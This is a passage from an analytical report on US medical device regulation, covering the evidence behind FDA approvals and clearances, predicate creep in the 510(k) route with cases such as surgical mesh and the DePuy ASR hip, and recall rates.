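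A regulator could require the test from both firms, but in Shavell's model it cannot tell how dangerous each firm's product is. It therefore sets one standard, which is too strict for safer products and too lax for more dangerous ones. The best policy is usually to use both regulation and lawsuits. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the fear of damages pushes firms with more dangerous products to exceed it.

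The possibility of lawsuits is probably the best theoretical argument for requiring less proof before sale, but the argument fails when victims rarely sue or firms have too little money to pay damages. In those cases, the standard of proof should be as high as it would be without lawsuits.

Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such a firm may take too little care, and may enter a business too dangerous to be worthwhile. It also has little reason to insure itself, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward damages it could never have paid anyway. The problem is milder where firms are liable only for negligence, because a firm can then avoid liability by taking proper care.

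The remedies have drawbacks too. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can check their precautions, but otherwise it can make them less careful. Rules requiring minimum assets may keep out firms that ought to be in business, according to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Required testing works without anyone having to collect damages afterwards, but it does not make firms pay for the harm their products still cause, so too many firms may still enter a risky business.

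For devices, the main difficulty with relying on lawsuits instead of review is that the policy could attract small firms, which lawsuits deter least. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) argues that lighter review helps these firms most, because they find delays hardest to finance.

*Riegel* shields PMA devices from most injury suits, so lawsuits are unlikely to make up for lighter review of a PMA device unless the FDA also moves it to a lower class.

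### What the models predict for devices

Lighter review should increase harm when the tests it removes would have caught faults that nothing else catches in time. This is likely for an implant that wears out after five years, especially if its design is new and engineers do not yet know how it fails. Injuries per device in use should then rise, most of all for devices made by firms that victims cannot sue or that could not pay damages.

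Harm should stay about the same when the omitted tests rarely caught problems, or when industry standards and lawsuits already make firms take the same precautions. The Goldenhot thermometer is probably an example. Harm should also stay the same if the law changes but reviewers keep asking for the same evidence, as they may have done for years after 1997.

Lighter review can also reduce harm. Better versions of a device may reach patients sooner and replace worse ones, or the maker may lose a legal defence that came with the heavier review and so take more care. Rogers gives the second explanation for a fall in serious adverse events after the FDA moved some devices from class II to class I. Comparing large and small firms helps to distinguish the two explanations. The threat of lawsuits should improve safety mainly at large firms, which have assets to lose, while better products should improve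 it wherever patients get the new versions, whatever the size of the firm.

Any of these tests needs a rate, not just a count. Suppose the bench test in the invented example is so cheap that makers submit 1,500 devices instead of 1,000, with the same proportion of harmful ones. The number of harmful devices on sale rises from 30 to 45, but they still make up 3.1 percent of all devices on sale. Recalls would rise by 50 percent even though the average device was no more dangerous.

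## What evidence approved devices actually had

Several groups of researchers have graded the studies behind approved devices and found that randomised trials are in the minority even under premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's strictest route. For each PMA, the FDA publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data that describes the clinical studies and explains the agency's decision. The researchers recorded how each study chose its patients, what it compared them with and what it measured.

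### Control groups and endpoints

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the device or a comparison treatment. The two groups therefore differ at the start only by luck, and doctors treat both during the same period. If the trial is also blinded, patients (and ideally the people assessing them) do not know who received the device. Blinding matters most for outcomes such as pain, which patients may rate differently if they know they received the device.

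A company can instead give the device to every patient and compare the results with a nonconcurrent control, meaning data from the past. Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, describe three kinds:

- A historical control is the results of patients in an earlier study.
- An objective performance criterion is a numerical target drawn from earlier trials or registries.
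- A performance goal is also a number, but it usually rests on weaker data. One such goal is that more than 85 percent of patients should have no major adverse event after cochlear implant surgery.

The FDA's own guidance ranks blinded randomised trials first among study designs, according to *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025). Single-group studies with historical controls rank near the bottom, and single-group studies that use either kind of numerical target rank last.

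Old data make a weak control because care can improve over time. In an invented example, a company tests a new stent for narrowed leg arteries in 200 patients, and 26 of them (13 percent) have a serious complication within a year. Only 10 percent of patients who get the standard treatment today have one, so the stent causes six extra complications in every 200 patients. But the company compares its results with a study from eleven years earlier, before drugs and surgical technique improved, in which 20 percent of patients had a serious complication after the standard treatment. Compared with that study, the stent seems to prevent about a third of complications. A randomised trial with 200 patients in each group would be too small to prove the harm, but it would be very unlikely to show a benefit.

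The choice of endpoint, the result a study sets out to measure, can mislead in a similar way. Patients with narrowed leg arteries want to walk without pain and keep the leg. A company testing a stent might instead measure whether the artery is still open after six months. This is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Suppose 90 percent of arteries stay open with the new stent and 80 percent with the old one. That difference helps patients only if keeping arteries open reduces pain or prevents amputations. Six months is also too short to learn whether the stent breaks in its third year.

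Companies have good reasons to use surrogates, which usually give an answer sooner and with fewer patients, but some surrogates are closer to the real outcome than others. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on US and European regulation, gives two examples from heart device files: whether doctors had to reopen the treated part of an artery, and whether they succeeded in implanting a lead. Reopening an artery takes a second procedure, which matters to the patient in its own right, while successful implantation is a much weaker sign of how the patient will do. Lora Lohr's pacemaker wire would probably have counted as a success by that measure, although it allegedly failed three years after she received it.

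### Original approvals of high-risk devices

The first systematic audit, *Strength of study evidence examined by the FDA in premarket approval* (Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, 2009), graded the 123 studies behind 78 premarket approvals for cardiovascular devices between 2000 and 2007. Only 33 of the studies (27 percent) were randomised and 17 (14 percent) were blinded. About two-thirds of the approvals rested on a single study, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about a third had at least one randomised trial behind them.

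The studies had 213 primary endpoints, and 88 percent of these were surrogates. Just over half of the endpoints had a control, and 31 percent of those controls were retrospective. Dhruva and colleagues also compared the number of patients enrolled with the number analysed, and the two differed in 122 of 157 cases. Missing patients are a problem because those who drop out may be the ones who did badly.

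The studies averaged 308 patients, but the smallest had 23. If none of those 23 had a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 percent.

A later audit covered every type of treatment device, which helps check whether heart devices were unusual. Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues (2015), in *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Conducted Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, examined all 28 high-risk treatment devices that first received premarket approval in 2010 or 2011. The FDA approved 26 of them on the basis of one pivotal study each, according to *Does FDA Have a Postmarket Surveillance Problem?* in the trade magazine MD+DI. The median pivotal study enrolled 241 patients, and 13 of the 30 had no comparison group. The median follow-up for the main measure of effectiveness was three months, although three-quarters of the devices were implants.

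Rathi and colleagues also looked for postmarket studies, which begin after approval and are supposed to fill such gaps. They found 204, and the FDA had required 33 of them. By late 2014, three to five years after approval, researchers had completed 6 of the required studies and 20 of the others. Five of the 28 devices had no postmarket studies.

The most recent of these audits covers original PMAs from 2019 to 2023. Mooghali and colleagues excluded diagnostic devices and those without a public summary or a pivotal study, leaving 88. For 52 of these (59 percent), at least one primary analysis of safety or effectiveness relied on a nonconcurrent control. Another 33 had concurrent controls throughout, and 3 had single-group studies with no control. The paper's abstract gives 51 percent instead of 59, apparently because its total includes 13 devices that the FDA approved without a pivotal study.

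Of the 52 devices, 39 were implants and 21 supported or sustained life. Most had only single-group studies. But in 7 cases the company tested effectiveness against a concurrent group and used the older data only for safety, so the 59 percent includes some devices with fairly strong evidence.

The 52 approvals involved 79 analyses with nonconcurrent controls, and 63 of these used performance goals, which the FDA ranks in its lowest tier. The devices met their endpoints in 78 of the 79 analyses, but this is less impressive because the sample contains only devices that won approval. It is more worrying that the FDA had not previously established any of the performance goals, so nobody had settled in advance what a good result would be for that type of device. The FDA's summaries also didn't explain where 11 of the goals came from.

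Old data can be a fair comparison if patients and treatment have not changed much. The historical control data were a median of 11.4 years old by the time of approval, and the summaries compared the old patients with the new ones in only 10 of the 79 analyses. The patients were similar in all 10, but an outside reader cannot tell whether they were similar in the other 69.

The summaries gave a reason for using a nonconcurrent control in only 3 of the 79 analyses. One reason was that the device had missed its endpoint against a concurrent comparison group. It was compared with a performance goal instead, which is close to choosing the test after seeing the result.

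### Changes to approved devices

A device can change a lot after its original PMA. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted every approval of a pacemaker, implantable defibrillator or similar device from 1979 to 2012. The FDA approved 77 original PMAs and 5,829 supplements, and 37 percent of the supplements changed the device's design. Supplements kept the median PMA active for 15 years.

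Rome and colleagues then examined 64 "180-day" supplements from 2010 to 2012, a type that often involves significant design changes. Only 15 (23 percent) included new clinical data. That can be reasonable, because engineers can test a new battery on a bench, and a trial of every small change would delay useful improvements. The risk comes from changes whose effects appear only in the body, or from a long series of small changes that together produce a device quite unlike the one in the original trial.

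Panel-track supplements, the one type that always requires clinical data, are rare. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) found 10,776 supplements to the 373 devices that received original PMAs between 2008 and 2019. Only 132 were panel-track, and 1,801 were 180-day supplements. Most of the rest were notices, typically about manufacturing.

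Even the panel-track files contain fairly little evidence. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg, 2017) examined 78 of these supplements from 2006 to 2015, using many of the same measures as the 2009 audit, which also covered 78 approvals.

| | Original cardiovascular PMAs, 2000–2007 (Dhruva and colleagues) | Panel-track supplements, all device types, 2006–2015 (Zheng and colleagues) |
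|---|---|---|
| Studies | 123 | 83 |
| Approvals resting on one study | 65% | 91% |
| Randomised studies | 27% | 45% |
| Blinded studies | 14% | 30% |
| Primary endpoints with a control | 52% | 38% |
| Surrogate primary endpoints | 88% | 81% |

The supplements had more randomisation and blinding, but fewer studies and a smaller share of endpoints with a control. Their studies had a median of 185 patients and a median follow-up of 180 days. In 40 percent of the studies, the age of some patients was missing, which makes it harder for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The FDA required a further study after approval for 37 percent of the supplements.

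### Devices cleared through 510(k)

Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical data. In the 1990s, Susan Alpert, then director of the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation, said that 10 percent of applications required it, according to *Clinical data required in 10% of 510(k)s, ODE Director Alpert says*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. The share had changed little by 2014.

A low share is reasonable if most new devices barely differ from their predicates. GAO (2009) reviewed a sample of 510(k) files from fiscal 2005 to 2007 and estimated that 86 percent of the cleared class II and III devices had the same technological characteristics as a device already on sale. But GAO also found that FDA databases listed a quarter of class II clearances between fiscal 2003 and 2007 as implantable, life-sustaining or otherwise a significant risk. If about 10 percent of 510(k) applications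 had clinical data in those years too, fewer than half of these riskier devices could have had any.

Published research is also scarce. *The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 510(k) Process* (Shah, Olavarria and colleagues, 2022) searched the medical database PubMed for a random sample of 1,000 of the 6,152 devices that the FDA cleared in 2013 and 2014, and found published research on 17.8 percent of the sample. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as 17.5 percent. Of the 375 papers that Shah and colleagues found, 47 reported randomised trials, and a quarter had an author with a clear conflict of interest.

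The result for implants is more troubling than the result for a random sample of 510(k) devices, which includes many that are unlikely to be the subject of a paper. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues took the first two implants cleared each year from 2008 to 2012 in each of five categories, 50 devices in all. According to the American College of Cardiology's *New Investigations Target FDA Approval and Safety of Implanted Medical Devices* (2014), they found public scientific data supporting equivalence for 8 of the 50 implants and for 31, or 3 percent, of the 1,105 older devices already on the market.

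These two studies counted only publicly available evidence, and the FDA may have seen more. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that a company could avoid filing a public summary by promising to send its supporting information to anyone who asked in writing. Some of the 42 implants may therefore have had good tests that were never made public, though a doctor choosing between two implants still couldn't use them.

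### Whether the evidence has changed since 1997

Rome and colleagues counted approvals back to 1979, but they checked for clinical data only in supplements from 2010 to 2012. The other audits of PMA files start in 2000 or later, so they provide no baseline for judging what the first least burdensome law did. The closest substitute is in Alpert's speech, which also covered a sample of 50 device trials then in progress. The FDA had required randomisation in "less than 60%" of them. That share could be much higher than the 27 percent Dhruva and colleagues found for 2000 to 2007, but the two figures are not comparable because Alpert's sample consisted of unfinished trials, and some of those devices may never have reached the market.

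The evidence since 2000 is mixed. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers 156 new high-risk cardiovascular devices from 2005 to 2020 and reports that 59 of 165 pivotal trials (36 percent) were randomised. This is higher than the 27 percent that Dhruva and colleagues found, but it may not show an improvement. They counted all the studies that supported an approval, while the later figure covers only pivotal trials, which one would expect to be stronger.

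Other research suggests the opposite. *Characteristics of pivotal clinical trials of FDA-approved endovascular devices* (Moon, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2023) compared trends in trials of devices used inside blood vessels before and after the 2012 Act. Damkjær and colleagues, who reviewed 139 studies of device regulation, describe the result as a shift towards less strict clinical data before approval and more required studies afterwards. They conclude that the FDA's demands have become less strict over time, but the study they cite for the shift covers only these devices. It also had no comparison group of devices outside the Act, so it cannot separate the effect of the new definition of "necessary" from the effects of the other changes in 2012.

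The use of control groups shows no clear trend either. In the 2000 to 2007 files, 36 percent of primary endpoints had a control that was not retrospective. In the 2019 to 2023 files, 38 percent of devices had concurrent controls for every primary analysis. Because one figure counts endpoints and the other counts devices, comparing them can only rule out a dramatic change. The share of 510(k) applications with clinical data also seems to have stayed at about a tenth since the 1990s. On balance, the evidence behind devices was weak soon after the 1997 Act and has probably not become much stronger or weaker since.

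Some of the researchers blame the law. Joseph Ross, who worked on both the 2015 and 2025 audits, told MD+DI that the least burdensome requirement makes it harder for the FDA to ask for postmarket data. The explanation is plausible, because the FDA's 2019 guidance recommends using targets drawn from earlier data to make trials smaller. But companies already relied on such targets before that guidance. Mooghali and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most high-risk cardiovascular devices approved from 2000 to 2011 had no concurrent comparison.

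Evidence is also thin in Europe, where Congress's least burdensome clauses do not apply. Fraser and colleagues reviewed 641 studies of 114 high-risk devices for a project funded by the European Union. Randomised trials made up 19 percent of the cardiovascular studies, 9 percent of the orthopaedic studies and 29 percent of the diabetes device studies. These percentages show that devices can have weak evidence without such clauses, but they do not show which system is stricter, because the sample included studies published after approval.

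The FDA says devices are hard to test in the way companies test drugs. In 2017, FDA officials Owen Faris and Jeffrey Shuren argued that practical limits often call for other trial designs, and that a blinded trial of an implant may not be feasible (Brennan, 2017, *FDA Offers its Views on Medical Device Trials*). Such a trial may require sham surgery, which exposes patients to risk without benefiting them. Mooghali and colleagues accept that nonconcurrent controls can be justified, for example when a disease has a high and predictable death rate, but object that the FDA's summaries almost never include such a justification. The difficulty of testing probably explains part of the weak evidence, but the public files do not show how much.

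### Weak proof and unsafe devices

Limited evidence in an approval file gives weak assurance that a device is safe, but it does not show that the device is unsafe. The figures above do not measure what happened to patients after approval or whether devices with weaker studies are recalled more often.

Later trials give some idea of what limited evidence at approval can miss. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) followed up on the 204 postmarket studies of the 28 devices from 2010 and 2011. By then, 33 studies that compared two or more groups had published final results. Of these, 22 aimed to show that one treatment was better than another. Ten succeeded and 12 failed, including 2 in which the treatment under test was worse. Four of the 33 studies described device-related safety concerns in their published abstracts.

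One of the trials, a large double-blind test, found that a gel doctors inject into arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a placebo. In another, investigators stopped testing a device for brain aneurysms because many of the patients who received it died or became dependent on care. The knee trial also weakens the FDA's argument a little, because it shows that a blinded trial is sometimes possible for a high-risk device.

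A failed superiority trial does not prove that a device is harmful, since the device may be as good as the alternative. The published trials also may not be typical, because final results were available for only 75 of the 204 studies by January 2020, eight to ten years after the FDA approved the devices.

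## Case histories of devices cleared by comparison with older ones

A 510(k) reviewer does not have to compare a new device with its predicate's own predicate, and since 1990 manufacturers have not had to show a chain of clearances back to a device from before 1976, so small changes can add up. Suppose each new device keeps a random 90 percent of its predicate's features. After seven steps, the device shares only about 48 percent of its features with the original, even though each reviewer saw a 90 percent match.

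Critics call this drift "predicate creep". Pai compared the published descriptions of devices with those of their predicates from 2003 to 2020 and found them about as similar at the end of the period as at the start. That is reassuring about each step but not about the whole chain, because drift comes from small changes adding up.

Case histories can show how drift happens and how it can hurt patients, but not how often it does so, because researchers usually pick devices that have already failed. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) chose the cases in *Left to Their Own Devices* as illustrations and said they could not estimate how common the problems were.

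### The surgical mesh network

Surgical mesh is a sheet of material that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, such as the abdominal wall around a hernia. It was traditionally a class II device, and every mesh on the US market by 2018 had been cleared through the 510(k) pathway.

In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Because the study included every mesh from those years, not just the failures, it is better evidence about ordinary practice than most case histories. The typical new mesh cited one predicate, and the predicates were about four and a half years old on average. But those predicates had predicates of their own, so the median mesh had 33 ancestors, and one had 165.

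All these chains ran through 400 earlier devices. Zargar and Carr attribute 97 percent of them to six meshes that were on sale before 1976, when makers did not have to prove safety or effectiveness. That figure may count some meshes twice, since a mesh can descend from more than one of the six. A firmer result is that 52 of the 74 new meshes with a named predicate traced back to a mesh from before 1976. For the other 22, the chain ended at a device with no recorded predicate.

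Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and none of the eleven had clinical data in its public file. These are six of them:

| Mesh | Year cleared | Descendants | Evidence in the public file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersilene | On sale before 1976 | 183 | None |
| Supple Peri-Guard | 1992 | 167 | None |
| Bard Marlex Mesh Dart | 1992 | 162 | None |
| Prolene | On sale before 1976 | 120 | None |
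| Modified Prolene | 1996 | 119 | A burst strength test |
| Surgical Fabrics | 1996 | 103 | Bench tests, without details |

Three of the 400 earlier devices were later recalled for flaws in design or materials. By then they had been on sale for three to five years, long enough for other makers to cite them, and 12 of the 74 new meshes (16 percent) descended from at least one of them. Those 12 were not necessarily all faulty, since a mesh without a frame, for instance, could not have inherited a flaw in an earlier patch's frame. But the FDA publishes only a device's immediate predicates, so a surgeon would have had to reconstruct the chain to learn that a mesh descended from a recalled device.

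### From a hernia mesh to the pelvic floor

The mesh listed as Surgical Fabrics has the same clearance number as Boston Scientific's ProteGen Sling, a device for women who leak urine when they cough or exercise. It was cleared by comparison with Mersilene, a polyester mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. Nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, and little was known about what properties a mesh would need there.

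In 1999, a study of 34 women with the sling found that half of the implants had eroded through the vaginal wall. Boston Scientific recalled 20,000 of the slings (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2023, *Trans vaginal mesh. Part 1*). Zargar and Carr count three recalled ancestor devices but leave this one out, so their figure of 16 percent is probably too low.

Makers also sold mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder or another organ sinks into the vagina. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced 61 devices to two older ones, Mersilene and ProteGen, and found no clinical trial evidence in any of the applications for clearance. The first randomised trials came out a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. A review of such trials concluded that permanent mesh may make prolapse less likely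 to return, but women who receive it have more repeat operations and more bladder damage.

In 2012, the FDA ordered makers to study the meshes they were already selling. Heneghan and colleagues examined the outcomes of the 119 orders as of March 2017. In 79 cases the maker had stopped selling the device, and in 26 it had changed the indication so that the order no longer applied. Only 11 orders had led to studies. There were seven studies in all, and none had reported results. Any plan to collect evidence after sale has this serious weakness, because a maker can drop the product instead of testing it, leaving patients who already have the implant without the evidence a study could have provided.

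The FDA moved prolapse mesh from class II to class III in 2016, which required makers to obtain premarket approval. In April 2019, 23 years after the ProteGen clearance, it ordered the two remaining makers to stop selling the mesh. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that the agency had wanted evidence that the mesh "worked better than surgery without the use of mesh".

It did not cover mesh for urinary incontinence or mesh that surgeons place through the abdomen, as ACOG (2025), the US professional body for obstetricians and gynaecologists, points out. One device whose clearance traces back to ProteGen is an incontinence tape that the FDA cleared in 1998. Later evidence suggests that slings of this type are safe and effective, according to Heneghan and colleagues. The equivalence test therefore gave regulators no way to distinguish this useful product from the harmful one,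 because the clearance of both traced back to the same untested device.

### The DePuy ASR hip

The ASR XL was an artificial hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA files to trace the implant's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades.

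DePuy justified the hip's design one feature at a time. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, although the ball was larger than those in its predicates. No earlier device had combined all three features. Ardaugh and colleagues call this use of different devices for different features a "split predicate". The chain of predicates ended at three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that surgeons had abandoned all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips. DePuy could still rely on them because the FDA had never ordered them off the market.

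In some patients, the two metal surfaces wore against each other and released cobalt and chromium particles, which can inflame the tissue around the joint. Evidence that the implants were failing came from national joint registries, which record how many patients receive each type of implant and how many later need a revision (an operation to repair or replace it). Researchers can therefore calculate a failure rate from registry data, which they can't do from MAUDE reports.

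In 2007, the year before the US clearance, the Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR, according to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. This report probably concerned the resurfacing version, which caps the thigh bone instead of replacing its top. About 10.9 percent of those implants needed revision within five years, compared with 4 percent of other resurfacing implants, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. In September 2008, two months after the clearance, the registry also reported a high revision rate for the ASR XL.

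DePuy withdrew its ASR XL hip implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported a five-year revision rate of about 13 percent for the implant, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled it worldwide. In May 2011, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to run postmarket studies, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) records.

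Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the ASR was already doing worse than conventional hips after nine months in the Australian data. A trial with 200 patients in each group and five years of follow-up almost certainly would have revealed it, since one would expect about 26 revisions with the ASR and 6 with a conventional hip. But a trial with three months of follow-up, the median in the 2015 audit by Rathi and colleagues, could easily have missed it.

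If the law had worked as Congress intended, the ASR XL would not have gone through 510(k). Metal-on-metal hips were among the older class III device types for which the FDA had yet to require PMAs or assign a lower class. Congress set a 1996 deadline for these decisions. Hines and colleagues followed 135 such types and found that the FDA had dealt with 38 percent by the deadline and that 22 were still unresolved about fourteen years later. The FDA did not require PMAs for metal-on-metal hips until 2016. The ASR is therefore better evidence of what happens when a high-risk implant gets the lighter review than of how that review works for the moderate-risk devices it is meant for.

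### A cancer test, a knee implant and a surgical robot

In 2008, the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which examines gene activity in a tumour to suggest where in the body the cancer began. Hines and colleagues found that its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disease, cleared in 2005, whose own predicate was a 1995 system that screens for illegal drugs. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but they have little else in common. Hines and colleagues argue that the cancer test's resemblance to a drug screen was no reason to think it accurate, so any assurance had to come from data on the test itself. They do not show that the test was inaccurate.

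The Menaflex, an implant for damaged knee cartilage, is a worse case because it was cleared after a trial had shown no benefit on any of the three main clinical measures. Its maker, ReGen, had run the two-year randomised trial to support an application for premarket approval (PMA). ReGen then applied for 510(k) clearance instead, on the grounds that the implant was a surgical mesh. An FDA reviewer objected that none of the older meshes used for comparison went into a weight-bearing joint. The agency rejected two applications and cleared the third in December 2008. Its own report the next year described heavy pressure from the company and members of Congress, and criticised the agency's handling of the review.

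The da Vinci Si, a robot whose arms a surgeon controls from a console, shows how a chain of comparisons can link a complex machine to simple devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced it to 50 devices, the oldest from 1981. They looked at FDA product codes because comparing the engineering of all 50 would have been slow and much of the information is not public. Each code groups devices with the same use and technology, so a new code in the chain suggests an important change. They found 15 codes, including those for surgical gauze, operating tables and freezing probes.

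Looking for new codes is an easy way to find places where drift may have occurred, but a new code does not show that a device is dangerous. Building robots from parts that engineers already understand is sensible, but the combination may not have been tested. An earlier study of robotic surgery systems and their predicates, cited by Lefkovich and Rothenberg, found clinical data in only 7 percent of the clearances and no supporting data in 28 percent.

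### Drift under premarket approval: the Sprint Fidelis lead

A device with premarket approval (PMA) can also come to differ from the version supported by the original evidence, because manufacturers can change it through supplements, most of which need no new clinical data. In 2004, the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, as a supplement. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007) lists it under a PMA whose number dates from 1992.

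Medtronic's defibrillator lead tended to fracture, which could make the defibrillator give painful shocks for no reason or fail to give one when the patient needed it. Dhruva and Redberg (2012), in *Medical Device Regulation: Time to Improve Performance*, report that independent cardiologists recognised the problem three years after approval, before the FDA and Medtronic did.

By the time of the Class I recall in October 2007, doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the leads, 172,000 of them in the United States. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information*, a letter to doctors, identified five deaths to which a fracture may have contributed. Patients had to choose between a risky operation to remove the lead and living with the chance that it would break. Because the lead had premarket approval, *Riegel* protected Medtronic from most injury suits.

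Sprint Fidelis and the ASR were both new versions of familiar implants, and their faults appeared only after months or years in the body. Moving a device from 510(k) to PMA would not solve that problem if the manufacturer could still release modified versions without new clinical evidence.

### Whether to replace the equivalence test

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, to review the 510(k) route. Its 2011 report concluded that the route should be replaced. The committee argued that a finding of equivalence shows only how a new device compares with an old one, and that most of the old ones never had a systematic review of their safety and effectiveness. In its view, no reform could make 510(k) a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The committee listed what a replacement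 would need, including a sound scientific basis, predictable and fair procedures, and enough authority to keep devices safe and effective throughout their life cycle, but it did not offer a finished design.

The committee also said that it saw no public health crisis and was not suggesting that any particular 510(k) device was unsafe. It therefore criticized the route for not assuring that devices were safe, without relying on a known number of injuries.

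*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) gives the fullest defence of the route. Shapiro is a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, Gibbs's firm, whose clients benefit from the route, but several of the paper's arguments are good. Shapiro argues, for example, that the committee relied on outdated information. It cited *Lohr*, which concerned a wire cleared in 1982, before Congress defined substantial equivalence in law in 1990 and confirmed that the FDA could demand clinical data. The Supreme Court's figure of 20 hours for an average review came from testimony in 1987. By 2014, some applications ran to thousands of pages.

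Shapiro also compares 510(k) to common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions instead of deciding every case from scratch. Reviewers can concentrate on what is new about a device. If the FDA has already examined a coating on a hip implant, it can use what it learned to review a knee implant with the same coating. Under a PMA, each maker normally has to prove everything again, because the FDA may not use one company's data to judge another's device without permission.

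Shapiro found that the median predicate in a sample of 200 clearances was less than four and a half years old, and argues that makers have little reason to cite very old technology. The mesh study found almost the same average age, but the new meshes still descended from devices that nobody had tested in a trial, so a recent predicate is little assurance of safety. If makers cite predicates after four or five years, and a fault takes three to five years to produce a recall, makers can cite a faulty design as a predicate before anyone knows about the fault.

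The main disagreement is whether reviewers can judge a device's risks one part at a time. Shapiro says they usually can for class I and II devices, by separately checking electrical safety, sterility, mechanical strength and the like. That is convincing for a thermometer but fails for a device like the ASR, where the danger came from features working together inside a moving joint. Shapiro replies that leftover class III devices such as metal hips are a transitional problem and should not count against 510(k). That is fair, but prolapse mesh was in class II for most of its history, and a strength test on the fabric could not show how the mesh would behave in the vaginal wall.

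The FDA was slow to correct its mistake on vaginal mesh. It first warned the public in 2008, proposed moving the mesh to class III in 2014, completed the move in 2016 and ended sales for prolapse in 2019. Shapiro treats the reclassification as proof that the system can correct its mistakes.

### What the FDA has done about predicates

A device can still serve as a predicate after a voluntary recall, and nearly all recalls are voluntary. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept such predicates. The FDA has cancelled clearances, about 100 times by Shapiro's account. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have used the reclassification procedure instead of cancelling Menaflex's clearance.

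The agency's 2014 guidance lets a maker combine features from several predicates if the new device passes the whole equivalence test against each one. A maker therefore cannot take the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use, but it can still combine features from several hip implants, as DePuy did.

In September 2023, the FDA published draft guidance on how makers should choose a predicate. It recommends a device that was cleared using well-established test methods, performs at least as well as expected, and has no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Makers following this advice would not have used ProteGen as a predicate in later applications. But the guidance is only a recommendation, and the law on which predicates are eligible has not changed. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices have a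 recalled predicate. Recall records are needed to determine whether those devices are more likely to be recalled themselves.

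## What recall records show about lighter review

Most serious recalls involve devices that reached the market through 510(k), but most devices reach the market that way. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71 percent) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19 percent) had a PMA, and 8 (7 percent) were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

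### The missing denominator

The 71 percent is a share of recalls, so comparing how often 510(k) and PMA devices fail also requires knowing how many of each are on the market. Hall (2011), a law professor who also advised a national 510(k) coalition and ran a device start-up, raised this objection before a Senate committee in *Written Statement*. Hall pointed out that the FDA received about 3,500 510(k) applications a year, compared with 20 to 40 PMA applications. If devices from both routes were equally prone to recalls, about 99 percent of recalls would involve 510(k) devices, so 71 percent is low.

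Hall counted 118 Class I recalls over the same five years, 95 of them involving 510(k) devices. After excluding six counterfeit or sham products, Hall divided the remaining 89 by the 19,873 applications the FDA receives in an average five years, which gave a rate of 0.45 percent. This is an approximation, because the recalled devices and the applications are not the same group. Some of the recalled devices went on sale before 2005, and devices cleared in 2009 had had little time to fail.

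A better method is to start with a set of devices and check which are later recalled. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, took all 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or originally approved from 2008 to 2017 and checked for recalls up to the end of 2019. They expected 510(k) devices to have a higher risk of recall.

| | 510(k) | Original PMA |
|---|---|---|
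| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| With any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
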